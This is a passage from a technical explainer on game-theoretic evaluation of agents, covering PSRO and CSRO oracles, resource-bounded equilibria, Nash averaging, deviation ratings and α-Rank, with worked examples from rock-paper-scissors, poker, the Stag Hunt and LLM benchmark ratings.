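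The model needed information about its opponents, and without it, its programs lost to one opponent by 614 points. Giving it too few opponents also hurt. LinearRefinement's worst loss was 183.2 when it was given only the code of opponents above the minimum weight, compared with 37.7 when it was given the top five. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest policy, so the model writes a program to beat only that opponent. The top-five rule did better in three of the four versions where they compared the two filters.

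Of the CSRO versions, AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss, but its margin of error is 20.3 points, so it may not be ahead of LinearRefinement. The number of runs is unclear, since the main table lists five and the appendix three. AlphaEvolve also earned the least on average. Weak opponents lose their weight in the equilibrium, so a strong oracle gains little by learning to exploit them. An evaluator who wants partners that punish mistakes might get more of them from LinearRefinement.

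The second test was Leduc poker over 100 hands. The table shows average returns against three fixed opponents, one of which plays a near-equilibrium strategy in every hand.

| Method | Near-equilibrium player | Always calls | Always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO: AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| CSRO: LinearRefinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 |
| CSRO: ZeroShot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
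| Near-equilibrium player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

Stronger refinement gave higher returns on average, and AlphaEvolve won far more from the player that always calls than the near-equilibrium player did. Hennes and colleagues treat AlphaEvolve's loss of 4.4 to the near-equilibrium player as an approximate measure of exploitability, but the near-equilibrium player doesn't target its opponents' weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of random throws but loses every time to "always paper". Similarly, an opponent trained specifically to beat the AlphaEvolve mixture might win much more than 4.4.

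An evaluator can read these partners' code, which helps to explain why a tested agent lost to one of them. The best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score gets 32 times the vote. The best poker program values a raise at

f × pot + (1 − f) × (e × pot′ − c)

where f is the estimated chance that the opponent folds, e is the chance of winning if the cards are shown, pot′ is the pot after a call, and c is the cost of the raise. Against a player that always calls, f falls towards zero and the program raises only with strong cards. Against one that always folds, it raises with anything.

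The comments are less reliable than the code. The poker program's opening comment describes a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code has no such parameter.

CSRO calls the language model only to write a program, whereas the Gemma agent makes 1,000 calls per match. But Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably saw rock-paper-scissors strategies in its training data. They also leave open whether the method works in games such as StarCraft, where the game state may be too complex to fit in a prompt.

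### What a missed response does to the pool

In the pool of Rock and Paper, all the equilibrium weight is on Paper. Scissors would earn 1 against it, but suppose a weak oracle instead returns a policy that plays Paper 90 per cent of the time and Scissors 10 per cent. This near-copy of Paper earns 0.1 against Paper, so the loop accepts it. It beats both older policies and takes all the weight in the new equilibrium. A full training run has reduced the equilibrium's exploitability only from 2 to 1.8.

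If the oracle finds nothing better than Paper, the loop stops. The measured exploitability is then 0, but the true value is still 2. Scissors never joins the pool, so an agent that always plays Paper can finish the evaluation without losing a match. Even when the loop continues, a missed partner affects the later ones, because they train against an equilibrium that leaves it out.

Measured regret is too low in such cases because it depends on what the oracle found. If the oracle returns π̂ against a mixture σ, then

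u(π̂, σ) − u(σ, σ) ≤ max_π u(π, σ) − u(σ, σ)

The left side is the measured regret and the right side is the true regret. With exact payoffs, the measured regret is a lower bound on the true regret. So if each method measures regret with its own oracle, a method with a weak oracle can appear closer to equilibrium than one with a strong oracle. A fair comparison uses the same oracle to attack both final mixtures.

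Oracle errors can also add a useful partner by accident. In the five-strategy game of the previous section, an exact oracle never adds D to a pool of Rock, Paper and Scissors. A CSRO run that used up its ten revisions could add a losing policy like D, which would expose an agent that always plays T. Adding a weak policy can't raise population exploitability, because a mixture can give it zero weight.

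### Resource-bounded Nash equilibrium

*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) defines the stopping point of a loop with an imperfect oracle. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates fake data and another, the classifier, tries to tell it from real data. The paper treats this contest as a finite zero-sum game and solves it with Parallel Nash Memory, which works like double oracle but accepts approximate responses.

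A resource-bounded best response is a policy that earns at least as much as any other policy the player's search can return with the available computing power. Two mixtures form a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium if running the search once more would give neither player a policy that earns more than its current mixture. If the search can find only Rock and Paper, both players choosing Paper is such an equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues interpret the result as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE [Nash equilibrium]".

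At a resource-bounded equilibrium, the quality of the search limits each player's true regret. Suppose each player's search always finds a policy whose payoff is within ε of the best possible. The player's current mixture earns at least as much as that policy, so no player can gain more than ε by deviating, and exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game is at most 2ε. In a large game, however, ε is usually unknown, because measuring it would require the exact best response.

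If payoffs are exact and the search always returns the same policy for the same mixture, the loop must eventually reach a resource-bounded equilibrium, because the search can return only finitely many policies and the loop keeps them all. When the search starts from random points, one failed search is weak evidence that no better policy exists. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore discarded failed responses in their experiments and continued for a preset number of rounds.

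### Situations that training never reached

A partner can be a perfect best response to its training mixture and still act arbitrarily in situations that never arise in training. Suppose an oracle trains a partner for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always defects. Of the 1,023 possible histories of the opponent's moves, only ten occur in training. The partner's moves after the other 1,013 histories don't affect its payoff, so 2^1013 deterministic policies are equally good best responses. Some of them would reward an agent that cooperates in round one, and others would punish it or respond without any pattern. If the partner is a neural network, the policy it learns may depend on its random starting parameters and on how it generalises.

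When a tested agent opens by cooperating, this partner faces a situation in the second round that it never met in training. If the agent then scores badly, it may have failed to adapt, or the partner's moves may have had no pattern to adapt to, and the score doesn't show which. A high score is just as ambiguous, because the partner may have stopped playing sensibly.

Oliehoek and colleagues had a similar problem: their classifiers tended to overfit when trained as best responses. They added random points from the region around the data to the training set and labelled them as fake, so that the classifier also learned what to do there. A game-playing partner can similarly be trained against opponents that sometimes make random moves. This helps with situations close to those in training, but not with very different ones. For example, an opponent that cooperates only by mistake, 5 per cent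 of the time, cooperates in all of the first nine rounds about twice in a trillion matches.

Partners written as code also contain arbitrary choices, but an evaluator can see them. For example, until the poker program has relevant data, it treats an opponent as about equally likely to fold, call or raise. An evaluator who finds that a tested agent loses because of that assumption can change the line of code and rerun the match.

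### Restarts, seeds and stronger attacks

The simplest remedy for a failed search is to run it again from a different starting point. If each run independently has probability p of finding a better response, all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 90 per cent chance of at least one success requires 22 runs if p = 0.1 and 230 if p = 0.01. Restarts don't help if p is zero. For example, a network without memory will never learn to tell tit-for-tat from a partner that always defects, whatever its random seed.

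Running the whole loop with several seeds shows how much the pool depends on luck. With LinearRefinement and summaries, the five rock-paper-scissors runs averaged a return of 99.3, but the best run reached 171.8. Retraining one partner with several seeds also helps to interpret a failure. If the tested agent does badly against every version, the failure is less likely to be due to one version's odd habits, although the versions may still share a flaw because they had the same opponents and training method.

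A stronger oracle can also check the final mixture. Oliehoek and colleagues trained new networks of different sizes to attack finished solutions. Even small attackers could exploit an ordinary adversarial network, while large ones could barely exploit the solution from Parallel Nash Memory. But the attackers were all neural networks and may miss the same weaknesses, so an evaluator could also try a different kind of oracle, such as a language model that writes code.

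If the attack finds a better response, the evaluator can add it to the pool and continue the loop. If it finds none, the regret figure means little without a record of the type of oracle, the number of restarts and the amount of training used.

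## Weighting partners by Nash equilibrium

Once the search for partners ends, the evaluator has to decide how much each partner counts towards a tested agent's score. Equal weights are simple, but they let a duplicate partner change the score, as the first section showed. PSRO can easily produce near-duplicates when its oracle is imperfect.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses three made-up agents to show how badly this can distort a benchmark. In the example, task 3b is a minor variant of task 3.

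| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Task 3b | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| **Agent B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| **Agent C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

Adding the variant reverses the ranking, although it provides almost no new information about the agents. The same reversal can happen when the columns are partners instead of tasks.

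### Nash averaging

The remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, Nash averaging, takes its weights from a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, or meta-Nash. It starts from the probability pᵢⱼ that policy i beats policy j and converts it into log-odds:

Aᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ))

An even match gives 0, a 99 per cent chance of winning gives 4.6, and a 1 per cent chance gives −4.6. The matrix A is antisymmetric (Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ), so it can serve as the payoff table of a symmetric zero-sum game. The formula has no finite value if one policy always beats another, but the method works with any antisymmetric table, including the ordinary payoffs of a symmetric zero-sum game.

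Two imaginary players now each choose a mixture of policies from the pool. A player who chooses p against an opponent's q receives pᵀAq. The mixture p is an equilibrium strategy if no policy has a positive payoff against it, which means that every entry of Ap is zero or less. If there are several equilibrium strategies, Nash averaging picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which spreads the weight most evenly. This mixture, p*, is unique because any blend of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, and entropy is strictly concave. Each policy's score is its entry in Ap*, which is its average log-odds against the pool weighted by p*.

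Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when the pool contains two copies of C.

| | A | B | C₁ | C₂ | Equal-weight average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| **C₁** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C₂** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

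With a single C, p* is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and all three policies score 0. With two copies of C, any split of C's third between them still gives an equilibrium strategy. An even split has the highest entropy, so p* becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6), and the scores stay at 0. Weighting opponents equally falsely makes B look best, because B now beats two opponents and A loses to two. The Elo ratings used in chess have the same problem because they are essentially an equal-weight average of log-odds.

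### What the weights guarantee

Balduzzi and colleagues prove three properties. The first is clone invariance, meaning that adding a copy of a policy splits that policy's weight and leaves every score unchanged. The second is a form of continuity. If every entry of an estimated table is within ε of the true value, an equilibrium strategy for the estimated table is almost an equilibrium strategy for the true table, in that no policy gains more than ε against it. The third is that the weighting gives the answer most people would agree on in simple cases. All policies get equal weight in a purely cyclic game, while the policy with the highest rating in a purely transitive game gets all the weight, or shares it equally with any that tie for the top.

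Weak partners can't bias the scores either. If a new policy loses on average to p*, it can't have weight in any equilibrium, because every equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game is a best response to every other. Adding the policy to the table may remove some equilibria, but p* is still an equilibrium and still has the highest entropy, so the old scores don't change. This is useful for PSRO, whose first policies are often close to random. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that including every available task and agent has no downside for an evaluator except the extra computation.

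A second version of the method applies when the tested agents are separate from the pool. One player chooses among the tested agents to maximise the score, and the other chooses among the tasks or partners to minimise it. In the benchmark above, the equilibrium puts about 70 per cent of the weight on task 1 and 30 per cent on task 3. Agents A and C tie at 85.06, and B scores 85. Adding task 3b does not change the results because it gets no weight.

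### Partners that drop out of the test

A partner with no weight has no effect on a tested agent's score. In a transitive game with a single strongest partner, the evaluator could therefore delete all the other partners without changing any score. An agent that plays well against the strongest partner but wastes its advantage against weak ones would still get full marks.

The five-strategy game from the section on PSRO shows that this can hide a serious weakness. In that game, D loses 0.5 to Rock, Paper and Scissors but beats T every time. PSRO stopped without finding D, so suppose the evaluator adds both D and T to the pool by hand. Here are the scores under the two kinds of weights.

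| | Weight in p* | Nash average | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock, Paper, Scissors (each)** | 1/4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **D** | 0 | −0.125 | −0.1 |
| **T** | 1/4 | 0 | −0.2 |

Nash averaging ranks T joint first and gives D no weight. D is now in the pool, but it doesn't affect the score because it does badly against the equilibrium, which is also why PSRO never found it. Equal weights rank T last, which is more informative for the evaluator. So a final score can preserve clone invariance and equilibrium coverage, as Nash averaging does, and still have very poor response coverage.

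### A jump in the weights

The weights can also change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues take a cyclic table and add ε times a transitive one. With the policies named X, Y and Z, the sum is

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 1 + ε | 2ε − 1 |
| **Y** | −1 − ε | 0 | 1 + ε |
| **Z** | 1 − 2ε | −1 − ε | 0 |

For ε between 0 and 1/2, the weights are

p* = ((1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3, (1 + ε)/3)

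At ε = 1/2, X and Z each have half the weight. For any larger ε, X beats both others and p* jumps to (1, 0, 0).

Raising ε from 0.49 to 0.51 increases X's chance of beating Z from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent, a difference too small to detect reliably in a few hundred matches. Yet Z's weight falls from almost half to zero. Y's score drops from 0 to −1.51, because its good record against Z no longer counts. If a tested agent wins half its matches against X and 90 per cent against Z, its weighted win rate would fall from about 70 to 50 per cent.

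This is consistent with the continuity theorem, which guarantees only that the old mixture is still very hard to beat in the new table, not that the weights or the scores based on them stay close to their old values. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a smoother approximation to Nash equilibrium, but it lacks clone invariance.

They also give three reasons why Nash averaging may be the wrong tool. First, its results are only as good as the pool, and it can't detect a difference between two tasks if no agent in the data performs differently on them. Second, users don't control the weights and may have good reason to disagree with them. An evaluator might know, for example, that a deployed agent will mostly meet mediocre partners. Third, the method is adversarial, since it scores agents against the mixture that is hardest for them.

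Their own application illustrates the first caveat. When they applied Nash averaging to published scores of 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human player tied for first place. They suggest that agents had seemed better than people partly because the collection contained too many games that suited the agents. That is plausible, but the tie also depends on which agents were in the data.

### Games with several equilibria

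In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's choice of equilibrium matters little, since each one guarantees the same payoff. The choice does matter when the players' interests partly overlap. Wellman and colleagues give the example of two people who are choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert and would rather go together than alone.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
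| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each independently chooses their own favourite 60 per cent of the time. Suppose an evaluator weights partners by the column player's strategy in one of these equilibria. An agent in the row player's position that always chooses Bach would score 3 in the first equilibrium, 0 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which score the evaluator should report. The Stag Hunt, in the next section, raises the same problem.

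Choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy no longer solves the problem. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −12. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and swerving and driving straight both earn −1/12 on average.

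The ratings change completely if each driver gets a second, identical copy of "straight". In an equilibrium where one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, the second driver can toss a coin between the copies, which gives a total entropy of 0.693. The equilibrium where both drivers usually swerve reaches only 0.689, even after splitting the small weight on "straight" between the copies. The rule therefore switches to one of the lopsided equilibria. For the driver who swerves, swerving now earns −1 and going straight earns −12.

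Computation is harder too. In general games, even approximating a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case.

### Deviation ratings

Correlated equilibria avoid part of this difficulty by letting the players coordinate. In the concert game, the two people might agree to toss one coin, going to Bach together on heads and to Stravinsky together on tails. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution σ over combinations of choices that gives no player a reason to ignore the plan and commit in advance to one fixed strategy. Formally, if Gₚ is player p's payoff, the gain from committing to strategy a′ is

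δₚ(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a)]

and it must be zero or less for every player and every strategy. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition. Blends of coarse correlated equilibria meet it too, so linear programming can search them efficiently.

Having many such equilibria would still be a problem if a rating depended on which one the evaluator picked. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid this by selecting the gains instead of the equilibrium:

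1. Find a distribution that makes the largest gain from deviating, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Record the gains that can't go any lower as the ratings of those strategies, and hold them fixed.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

In the concert game, the best distribution is the shared coin toss, which gives each person an average of 2.5. The row player would get 1.5 by always going to Bach and 1 by always going to Stravinsky, so Bach is rated −1 and Stravinsky −1.5, where the highest possible rating is 0. The column player's ratings are reversed.

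Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and never rank a strategy below one that it dominates. The ratings are also clone invariant, meaning that adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change them. The copy only repeats a constraint that the problem already contains, so the same gains remain possible. Adding a policy that only mixes existing ones also leaves their ratings unchanged, and its own rating is the corresponding average of theirs. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant.

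The method gives unique ratings but may leave the partners' weights undetermined. The tested agent has to enter the game as one of the strategies, and a strong new agent can change the equilibrium and therefore the other agents' ratings.

To see how the ratings respond to a skewed population, Marris and colleagues used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they make the same choice. With equal weights, rock ranked first, but scissors ranked first when most of the sampled policies played close to paper. Deviation ratings gave all the strategies the same rating in both cases.

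They also tried using the ratings to decide which policies to keep. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. After each round, they took the meta-game's coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy and calculated how far it was from equilibrium in the full game. Selecting by deviation ratings reduced this distance both in a three-player version of a simple poker game and in Sheriff, a negotiation game with partly shared interests. Selecting by equal-weight averages reduced it only in the poker game. This is some evidence that deviation ratings help with equilibrium coverage in games that aren't zero-sum, but it comes from two small games and a very crude search.

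### Letting the partners separate the agents

Both 2025 papers apply these ideas to language models, using a game with three players. The reason for the third player is that a hostile task chooser may pick a task that no model can do. Every model then gets the same score, and the evaluation reveals nothing. In the three-player version, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. If T(m, t) is model m's score on task t, the payoffs are

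G₁ = T(m₁, t) − T(m₂, t),  G₂ = −G₁,  G₃ = |G₁|

The task player earns most from tasks that separate the two models, and an impossible task earns nothing.

Marris and colleagues applied this to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each stood out on a particular task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Elo and equal weighting produced almost the same ratings as each other, and both separated the four models. A tie avoids an arbitrary judgement about which skill matters more, but it doesn't help someone who needs a model for summarising.

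They also rated 20 Atari agents, including several much stronger than those in the 2018 study. The human player came 18th with equal weights and seventh with deviation ratings in the three-player game. The difference from the earlier tie for first place may reflect the stronger agents, the new method or both.

Liu and colleagues kept Nash equilibrium and repaired the entropy rule. Their "affinity entropy" uses a measure of how similar two strategies' payoffs are. In its simplest form, for a strategy A and two identical copies of B, it equals

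1 − x_A² − (x_B₁ + x_B₂)²

Affinity entropy is highest when A has half the weight and the copies of B share the other half. Ordinary entropy is highest when all three have equal weight, which gives B two thirds in total. Liu and colleagues start from the distribution with the highest affinity entropy, where payoffs have almost no influence on the players' choices. They then increase that influence in small steps and follow the solution until it approaches a Nash equilibrium.

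Their data came from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers of 17 models. In their version of the game, a "king" model faces a "rebel" model, and the rebel is penalized for choosing the same model as the king. At first, the equilibrium ranking differed from the Elo ranking by only a place or two for a few models. Then they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen substantially, but after 500 it was still first in both the Nash and the correlated-equilibrium rankings. With ordinary entropy, the equilibrium rankings also changed. When the added prompts were near-copies with slightly different payoffs, the new rankings changed only gradually.

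Gemini's first place is weak evidence about the models themselves, because Liu and colleagues warn that Gemini, as the judge, may have favoured its own answers. The test of clone invariance doesn't depend on a fair judge, since every ranking used the same judgements.

The choice of equilibrium had a large effect on the model ratings. Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which no player randomised and 128 approximate ones with mixed strategies, each giving different ratings. They checked how well players would do if each assumed that the others might be following a different one of the 128. The equilibrium their method selects had the highest total payoff under that uncertainty, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. But three models tied for first place in the correlated-equilibrium ratings and not in the Nash ratings, so the ranking still depends on which type of equilibrium is used,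 and the data can't determine that choice.

Liu and colleagues also simulated how ratings could influence a test as it grows. Each simulated model had an ability level for each of several skills, and each prompt tested some mixture of them. When new models had to top the Elo ranking, they specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts. Adding prompts that best separated an average pair of models made the specialisation worse. With equilibrium ratings, the models and prompts stayed more varied. Similarly, an evaluator who adds partners because they separate the average pair of agents might test the same ability repeatedly.

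An evaluator testing several agents could replace the prompts with partners. In the five-strategy game, for example, one agent might always play T and another might mix Rock, Paper and Scissors evenly, with Rock, Paper, Scissors and D as the partners. In the two-player version of Nash averaging, the partner player avoids D because the mixing agent gains 0.5 from it, so both agents score 0. In the three-player game, D is the only partner that separates the agents. The deviation ratings are 0 for the mixing agent and −1.5 for T, which reveals T's weakness against D.

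This works only if the pool contains D and the agents differ in how they handle it. If both agents lost to D by the same margin, the partner player would gain nothing by choosing D, and the agents could tie for first place despite sharing a flaw.

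## Weighting partners by α-Rank

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a meta-game can have many Nash equilibria with different weights, and finding even one may take too long. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) instead models populations whose members copy policies that earn more. It weights each policy by the share of time the populations would spend playing it.

### Mutants and takeovers

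The model has one population for each player's position in the game. Each population has m members, who all start with the same policy. The process then runs like this:

1. One member of one population, the mutant, switches to another policy chosen at random from the pool.
2. Two members of that population compare payoffs. If the first earns f and the second earns g, the first copies the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(α(f − g))).
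3. Step 2 repeats until the new policy has either taken over the population or died out.
4. A new mutant appears in the same population or another one.

The number α sets how strongly members favour the policy that earns more. If α is 0, a member copies the other policy with probability 1/2, regardless of earnings. If α is large, members almost always copy a policy that earns more and almost never copy one that earns less. Omidshafiei and colleagues assume that mutations are rare enough for step 3 to always finish before the next mutant appears. At most one population is therefore mixed at any time, and its members all face the same partners.

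Let Δ be the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the policy it is competing with. The number of mutants changes by one at a time, and a fall is e^(−αΔ) times as likely as a rise, however many mutants there are. The chance that a single mutant takes over, known as the fixation probability, is therefore the chance that a gambler with one chip reaches m chips before going broke:

ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), with ρ(0) = 1/m

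With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant has a 9.6 per cent chance of taking over if it earns 1 point more, 2 per cent if it earns the same and 0.07 per cent if it earns 1 point less. A mutant with an advantage of Δ is e^((m−1)αΔ) times as likely to take over as one with a disadvantage of the same size. A larger population therefore strengthens selection in much the same way as a larger α.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a combination of policies, one for each population. At each step, one population may switch to another of its policies. Each possible switch has probability ηρ(Δ), where η = 1/Σₖ(nₖ − 1) is the equal chance of selecting any one switch, ρ(Δ) is the chance that the selected switch happens, and nₖ is the number of policies in population k. Otherwise, the state stays the same. The weights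 are the chain's stationary distribution π, which gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. It satisfies πC = π, where C is the matrix of transition probabilities.

A symmetric two-player game needs only one population, so each state is a single policy. Here Δ is the mutant's payoff against a resident minus the resident's payoff against the mutant. In other games, α-Rank weights combinations of policies. An evaluator can get a weight for one partner by adding up the weights of all the combinations that include it. If the test has several partners at once, drawing a whole combination is better, because drawing the partners separately could mix policies that rarely occur together.

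### Sink components and the case against Nash

When α is large, the weight goes to the game's sink components, because the chain soon enters one and hardly ever leaves. They are defined on a graph with a node for each combination of policies and an arrow from one node to another wherever a single player could make that switch without earning less. A sink component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. In rock-paper-scissors, all three policies form one sink component. A sink component with only one node is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

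Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random walk inside a sink a Markov-Conley chain. They prove that every region where the replicator dynamics can stably end up contains at least one of these sinks. The sinks therefore roughly indicate where an evolutionary process would settle, and are much easier to compute than the process itself.

This connection to dynamics is part of Omidshafiei and colleagues' case against Nash equilibrium. Many learning processes never settle at an equilibrium, and they can cycle or behave chaotically even in small games. The paper describes Nash equilibrium as prescriptive, because it specifies what rational players should do, and α-Rank as descriptive, because it identifies which policies persist. The paper also notes that α-Rank's answer is unique. For any finite α, every fixation probability is positive, so the chain can move from any state to any other and therefore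 has exactly one stationary distribution.

The two methods can give very different weights. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash weights are 1/16 for rock, 5/8 for paper and 5/16 for scissors. α-Rank gives each policy a third when α is large, because the ranking then depends only on which policy wins each matchup. At intermediate values of α, the margin of victory also matters, and paper gets the most weight.

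Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply α-Rank to a collaborative task in which agents colour the nodes of a network. They train policies for several styles of play, simulate the combinations to fill a payoff table, and rank them to find which styles persist among co-players that learned separately. This aim makes sense for choosing an agent to deploy, but an evaluator may also need partners whose styles would not persist.

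α-Rank gives such partners almost no weight. In the data that Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed, one of seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo received all the weight. Among 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero from different stages of training, six shared practically everything. Four of ten simulated football agents got nothing. These results are reasonable for a ranking, but an evaluator who used the weights for scoring would be testing against a small part of the pool.

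The five-strategy game from the section on PSRO shows how this can hide a weakness. D loses to Rock, Paper and Scissors but beats T, which draws with the other three. With one population, m = 50 and a very large α, the weights are 32.5 per cent each for Rock, Paper and Scissors, 1.8 per cent for T and 0.6 per cent for D. D gets some weight only because of the draws, which allow a population playing Rock to drift to T by chance and then switch to D, which beats T. If T lost to the other three by even a hundredth of a point, both T and D would drop to zero. With the weights above, an agent that always plays T scores −0.006, so its weakness against D barely affects its score.

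### How the cost grows with the number of players

The chain has one state for every combination of policies. Omidshafiei and colleagues show that the time needed to find the stationary distribution grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Only one population can switch policies at a time, so most entries in the transition matrix are zero, which reduces the computation. With six players and four policies each, there are 4,096 states, but each can move directly to only 18 others.

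In *α^α-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) object to calling α-Rank tractable. N players with k policies each have k^N combinations, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten policies each, two players have 100 combinations and six have a million. Yang and colleagues argue that the method's input is really a list of N × k policies and a simulator, so its running time is exponential in the size of the input. They also conjecture that finding the top-ranked combination is NP-hard, which would make an efficient algorithm very unlikely to exist. They reason that checking an answer seems to require solving the whole problem, but this doesn't prove the conjecture.

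Both sides are right by their own measures. α-Rank takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table, which no known algorithm for Nash equilibrium can guarantee in general games. But the table has k^N cells for N players with k strategies each, and the evaluator has to fill it first. With six or more players, that may take too much computation. Yang and colleagues approximate α-Rank without storing the whole matrix and report results for about 33 million strategy combinations, though their method still needs exponential computation in the worst case.

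### Copies of a partner change the weights

Duplicate policies distort α-Rank but not Nash averaging. Omidshafiei and colleagues criticise Elo ratings for the same sensitivity to duplicates. The distortion in α-Rank follows from the equations above. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, with one population and an α so large that winning mutants always take over and losing ones never do. With one copy of each policy, each policy has a weight of one third.

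Now add a second copy of C. A mutant is equally likely to play any of the other policies in the pool. A population playing A loses to both copies of C, so it gives way twice as often as a population playing B or C, which loses to only one policy. In the long run, the chain must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

2π_A = π_B,  π_B = π_C₁ + π_C₂,  π_C₁ = π_C₂ = π_A

The solution is 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each copy of C. More copies push A's weight down further.

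| Copies of C | A | B | All copies of C together | Score of an agent that beats B and C but loses to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 5% | 48% | 48% | 95% |

The tested agent in the last column always loses to A and never changes how it plays, yet its score rises from 67 to 95 per cent. B's weight grows too, although B has no copies. A PSRO run that keeps finding near-copies of one policy could cause the same distortion, so an evaluator should check for duplicates before using these weights.

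### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each independently hunts stag with probability 3/4. Players get the highest payoff when both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer.

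For α-Rank, give each hunter a population of 50 and set α to 0.1. To leave "both stag", one population must switch to hare, which costs it 1 point. The chain then passes through a state where one hunts stag and the other hare. Leaving "both hare" costs the first population to switch 3 points. Using the ratio of fixation probabilities from above, and balancing the flow along each link of the chain,

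π(one particular mismatch) / π(both stag) = e^(−(m−1)α) = e^(−4.9)

π(both hare) / π(one particular mismatch) = e^(3(m−1)α) = e^(14.7)

Multiplying the two gives e^9.8, so the chain spends about 18,000 times as long in "both hare" as in "both stag". The table shows how the weights depend on α.

| α, with m = 50 | Both stag | Both hare | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 20.5% | 54.5% | 25.1% |
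| 0.05 | 0.7% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Omidshafiei and colleagues advise starting with a small α and increasing it until the ranking settles. Here it settles on hare. The weights also depend on the payoff units, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten.

We can also get the large-α weights by starting from an infinite α, where a switch that raises a player's payoff always succeeds and one that lowers it never does. "Both stag" and "both hare" are then separate sinks, so the chain can't move between them and has more than one stationary distribution. We can make the distribution unique again by letting every harmful switch succeed with the same small probability ε. The weight of each mismatch then equals both ε times the weight of "both stag" and ε times the weight of "both hare", so "both stag" and "both hare"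 have equal weight. As ε shrinks to zero, each gets half.

Both versions give a unique answer, and both put all the weight on sinks. Their answers can differ because they add noise differently. With a finite α, a mistake that loses a lot of payoff is much rarer than one that loses a little, but with a fixed ε all mistakes are equally likely. In the concert game from the previous section, where the two people prefer different concerts but want to go together, each concert gets half the weight either way because the game is symmetric. In the Stag Hunt, however, the evaluator's choice of noise determines what the test measures. The next table shows the scores of two simple agents.

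| Source of the partner's weights | Chance that the partner hunts stag | Agent that always hunts stag | Agent that always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag equilibrium | 1 | 4 | 3 |
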